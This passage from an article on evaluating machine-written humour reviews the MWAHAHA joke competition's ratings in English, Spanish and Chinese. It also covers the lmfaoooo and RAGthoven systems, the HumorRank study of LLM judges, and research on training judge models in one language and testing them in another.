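The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, with simple prompts. The table shows the final ratings that Šuppa and colleagues list for the baseline and for two entries whose methods are described below. The last two rows show how often each entry would beat the baseline, as estimated with the formula.

| | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 33 | 16 | 21 |
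| Systems sharing first place | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Highest rating | 1081 (baseline) | 1182 (RAGthoven) | 1120 (xxl_6699) |
| Baseline | 1081 | 1140 | 1053 |
| RAGthoven | 1045 | 1182 | 1045 |
| lmfaoooo | 1041 | 1091 | 1081 |
| RAGthoven's expected wins against the baseline (%) | 45 | 56 | 49 |
| lmfaoooo's expected wins against the baseline (%) | 44 | 43 | 54 |

The two teams' papers report the same values for all three of lmfaoooo's ratings. A much higher Spanish rating for the baseline, 1292, comes from the trial round, so it doesn't belong in the same table.

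In *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026), Castro confirmed to one team that its system shared first place in English with eight others, officially including the baseline.

Castro and colleagues write that most of the elaborate systems only marginally surpassed the baseline, but this overstates the results for the written jokes. No system had a higher rating than the baseline in English, one did in Spanish and five did in Chinese. The baseline was statistically tied with all six of these higher-rated entries.

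### Why the languages can't be compared

A rating shows how well a system did against the other entries in the same language, and a strong system gets a higher rating when its rivals are weak. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every Spanish system's rating would leave all the predicted votes unchanged. The baseline's highest rating is in Spanish, but that doesn't show that Gemini is funnier in Spanish.

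In the trial round, the Spanish baseline got 1292 points against five opponents, one of which had a rating of only 340. In the final two months later, it got 1140 against a larger field and with different votes. The drop presumably came mostly from these changes, not from worse jokes.

Even the gap between two systems depends on the voters. Suppose people really prefer system A's jokes to system B's 75 percent of the time, a gap of 191 rating points. If a fifth of the votes are reversed by mistake, A wins only 65 percent of them and the gap shrinks to 108 points. Wrong labels shrink a gain in accuracy in the same way. A language whose voters make more mistakes would therefore have ratings that are closer together, even if its systems differed just as much.

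The organisers could give the ratings a more useful reference point by entering jokes by professional comedians in each language as another contestant. They could then report how close each model came to the professionals in each language, though the comedians might not be equally good across languages.

### Choosing the best of fifty jokes

Tikhonov and Ivanov built their system, lmfaoooo, on the idea that current models can easily write many jokes but can't reliably tell which one an audience will like. For each item, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 first listed associations with the headline or words, then combined them into jokes. The system produced 50 candidates, including some with deliberately unlikely wording, and removed those that broke the rules or nearly duplicated others.

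A preference model, which predicts which of two jokes people will choose, then picked the winner. To build it, Tikhonov and Ivanov used a language model to describe seven to ten differences between the jokes in each pair that people had already compared. They grouped several thousand of these descriptions into 17 features, such as dark humour, exaggeration and wordplay. For a new pair, a language model judges which joke has more of each feature, and a simple statistical model weights these judgements to predict the winner. If past voters liked clear punchlines, for instance, the joke with the clearer punchline is rated more likely to win.

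Tikhonov and Ivanov used the same 17 features in English, Spanish and Chinese, and only the jokes and associations were in the target language. The model was trained on preferences from Humor Arena, a site where visitors compared 2,543 pairs of short jokes written by language models, apparently in English. Spanish and Chinese voters did not contribute to those preferences.

Before the competition, the team tested whether preferences carried over between Reddit users, paid annotators recruited through Scale AI, and visitors to Humor Arena. The table shows how often the preference model predicted people's choices correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent.

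| Trained on | Reddit (%) | Scale AI (%) | Humor Arena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| Scale AI | 72 | 64 | 66 |
| Humor Arena | 61 | 61 | 77 |

On Humor Arena, training on the Scale AI choices produced 0.59 of the improvement above 50 percent that training on Humor Arena data produced. Training on Reddit produced almost no improvement. The collections differed in their jokes as well as their voters, and Reddit votes also depend on how many users happen to see a joke. But since the losses between these three collections are so large, a loss between English and Chinese voters might have nothing to do with language.

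The model was right 77 percent of the time about Humor Arena visitors, but only 61 percent about the other two groups. Its accuracy on voters in the MWAHAHA competition was therefore probably closer to 61 percent, even in English.

### What the ranks show about taste

The lmfaoooo entry shared first place in English and Chinese and came second in Spanish. Its expected wins against the baseline were similar in Spanish (43 percent) and English (44 percent). It ranked lower in Spanish because one other system was significantly better, while none was in English, so the lower rank does not show that its preferences suited Spanish voters less.

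In Chinese it had the second-highest rating, 28 points above the baseline. Its 95 percent interval ran from 1031 to 1127, which includes the ratings of all eight systems that shared first place. The preference model may therefore have helped, made no difference or done slight harm in Chinese.

The ratings also measure the whole system, not only its method of choosing jokes. Claude and GPT-5 can write Chinese jokes without help, and a random choice from the 50 candidates might have been rated just as highly. Entering a second version that chose at random would have shown how much the preference model added in each language.

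To find the share of the gain recovered, researchers would also need a preference model trained on Chinese votes. This is now possible because Castro and colleagues have released the evaluation data. Researchers could train one model on the English votes and another on an equal number of Chinese votes, then compare how well each predicts the remaining Chinese votes. This would test the transfer of taste much more directly than the leaderboard does, because the result would not depend on how well any system writes.

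### RAGthoven's English joke collection

Šuppa and colleagues also used English material in every language. Their system, RAGthoven, first searches a collection of 98 jokes, mostly from English sources, for four related to the headline. It uses these as examples of comic techniques, such as taking a phrase literally or reversing two people's roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then plans a joke, writes 12 versions, criticises and revises them, and chooses the best, with a separate prompt for each of these four steps. The prompts are in English and identical for the three languages.

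RAGthoven did best in Spanish, where it led the baseline by 42 points. In English, the language of its prompts and most of its examples, it trailed the baseline by 36 points. Šuppa and colleagues treat the Spanish lead as suggestive because the two systems were statistically tied. They also warn that their rules for a good joke may fit English conventions better than Spanish or Chinese ones.

Compared with the baseline, RAGthoven was strongest in Spanish and lmfaoooo in Chinese. If the only cause were that English preferences suited one of these languages better, both entries should have been strongest in that language. The differences may come from the models that wrote the jokes, the baseline's strengths or chance.

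Adding more steps did not clearly help. Šuppa and colleagues tried versions in which the model determined when to plan, write, check and revise, with up to 36 rounds of work per joke. In their own judgement, based on only 12 English items, the results were no better than those of the simpler system. This is consistent with the success of the baseline.

### A Spanish competition with satirical headlines

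Later in 2026, several of the same organisers ran a new edition of HAHA, the series that produced the Spanish tweets used in the joke-recognition experiments. According to IberLEF's *HAHA* (2026), it had three tasks, all in Spanish: telling satirical headlines from real ones, recognising whether a person or a language model had written a joke, and writing jokes from headlines. The organisers scored the first two tasks by F1 and the third by votes between pairs of jokes, and published the results in June.

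A contest in one language can't measure cross-lingual transfer, but its data could be used to do so. Researchers could train a model on the English headlines from *The Onion*, give it the Spanish headline test, and compare its gain with the gain from training on Spanish headlines. The language would change while the kind of humour stayed much the same, unlike in the earlier comparison of English jokes and Spanish tweets.

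### Replacing the voters with a model

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a language model as the judge instead. Simply asking the model which joke is better works badly. In Tikhonov and Ivanov's test, the model's choice matched people's on 41 percent of the Reddit pairs, 32 percent of the Scale AI pairs and 37 percent of the Humor Arena pairs.

All three figures are worse than guessing, which is suspicious. If the judge always chose a winner on the Scale AI pairs, reversing its choices would be right 68 percent of the time, better than the trained preference model's 64 percent. A more likely explanation is that the judge sometimes declared a tie or gave an unusable answer, and these counted as errors.

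Ajayi and Mitra (2026) found in *HumorRank* that judges did declare too many ties when given such open instructions. The judges also tended to prefer longer jokes and jokes by models from their own family. When asked to score jokes one at a time, they often gave them all nearly the same score.

For HumorRank, Ajayi and Mitra therefore gave the judge more guidance. The judge compared two jokes, chose a winner or declared a tie, and labelled what made the winner work, such as absurdity or good timing, and what went wrong with the loser. Nine models wrote jokes for the 300 English headlines from MWAHAHA and 400 other English prompts. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) judged every pair of models on every prompt, for 25,200 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then converted the judge's choices into ratings.

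GPT-5 came first on both sets of prompts. On the headlines, it was rated 192 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which implies that it would win 75 percent of their comparisons. A second judge, Qwen 2.5, put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order.

Two model judges can agree because they share the same preferences, so Ajayi and Mitra also asked three people to compare 90 pairs of jokes. They made the comparisons difficult by using only pairs in which both jokes were funny. Agreement among the three people, corrected for chance, was 0.42. Agreement between Llama and each person ranged from 0.43 to 0.46, so Llama matched people about as well as they matched one another. With only three people and 90 pairs, however, the study could miss a considerable difference. The two models agreed more with each other (0.51) than either did with the people as a group, as was also the case with humour in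 Croatian tweets.

HumorGen, the 7-billion-parameter joke-writing model mentioned in the section on puns, came third or fourth, level with or ahead of much larger models. This result needs particular caution because Llama 3.3, which judged HumorGen, had also selected its training jokes. For each of 1,200 MWAHAHA prompts, Ajayi and Mitra trained HumorGen on the ten jokes that Llama ranked highest out of 24. It may have placed well because it learned to write jokes that Llama ranks highly, rather than jokes that people find funny.

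Further training on pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked jokes did not improve HumorGen, even when Llama judged the jokes. On the 400 varied prompts, its rating was 1124 with this extra training and 1128 without it. The first stage had already selected jokes by the same ranking, so the model may have had little left to learn from it.

HumorRank's model judges also separated the models much more than the MWAHAHA voters separated the leading entries. The lmfaoooo team used GPT-5 and two Claude models but did not beat Gemini 2.5 Flash in English. The two results don't contradict each other, because the systems and prompts differed. But a clear ranking from a model judge may not mean people would notice the difference.

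### Training a judge in one language and using it in another

HumorRank covers only English. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained judge models in English, Spanish and Basque and tested each one in all three languages. The models gave scores from 1 to 5 to answers to general instructions, so the results are about judging in general rather than judging humour.

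The training data were about 100,000 scored answers, written in English and machine-translated into the other two languages. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and the reference scores, averaged over three models with 8 billion parameters each.

| Tested in | Untrained | Trained on English | Trained on Spanish | Trained on Basque | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
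| English | 0.602 | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.793 |
| Spanish | 0.468 | 0.663 | 0.771 | 0.757 | 0.785 |
| Basque | 0.567 | 0.636 | 0.671 | 0.724 | 0.766 |

English training recovered about 0.64 of the gain from Spanish training in Spanish, and 0.44 of the gain from Basque training in Basque. Surprisingly, Basque training recovered 0.95 of the gain in Spanish, although the two languages are unrelated. The format may explain this, because the Spanish and Basque data both combined English scoring instructions with texts in another language, while the English data was entirely in English.

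Training on all three languages gave the best results in Spanish and Basque, but it used three times as much data. It did worse in English than training on English alone.

For Basque, a model's knowledge of the language mattered more than the language of its training examples. Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, scored 0.760 after training on English examples, while the ordinary Llama scored 0.717 after training on Basque examples.

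These gains may be weak evidence of agreement with people, because people did not set the reference scores. GPT-4o wrote the test answers, like the training data, to deserve particular scores. On FLASK, a benchmark that people scored, training on all three languages made the 70-billion-parameter Latxa worse. Its correlation with the human scores fell from 0.594 to 0.440 in English, from 0.476 to 0.350 in Spanish and from 0.424 to 0.336 in Basque. The 8-billion-parameter version improved in all three languages but remained below the larger one. GPT-5.2, without this training, did better than both, with correlations of 0.684 in English, 0.577 in Spanish and 0.606 in Basque.
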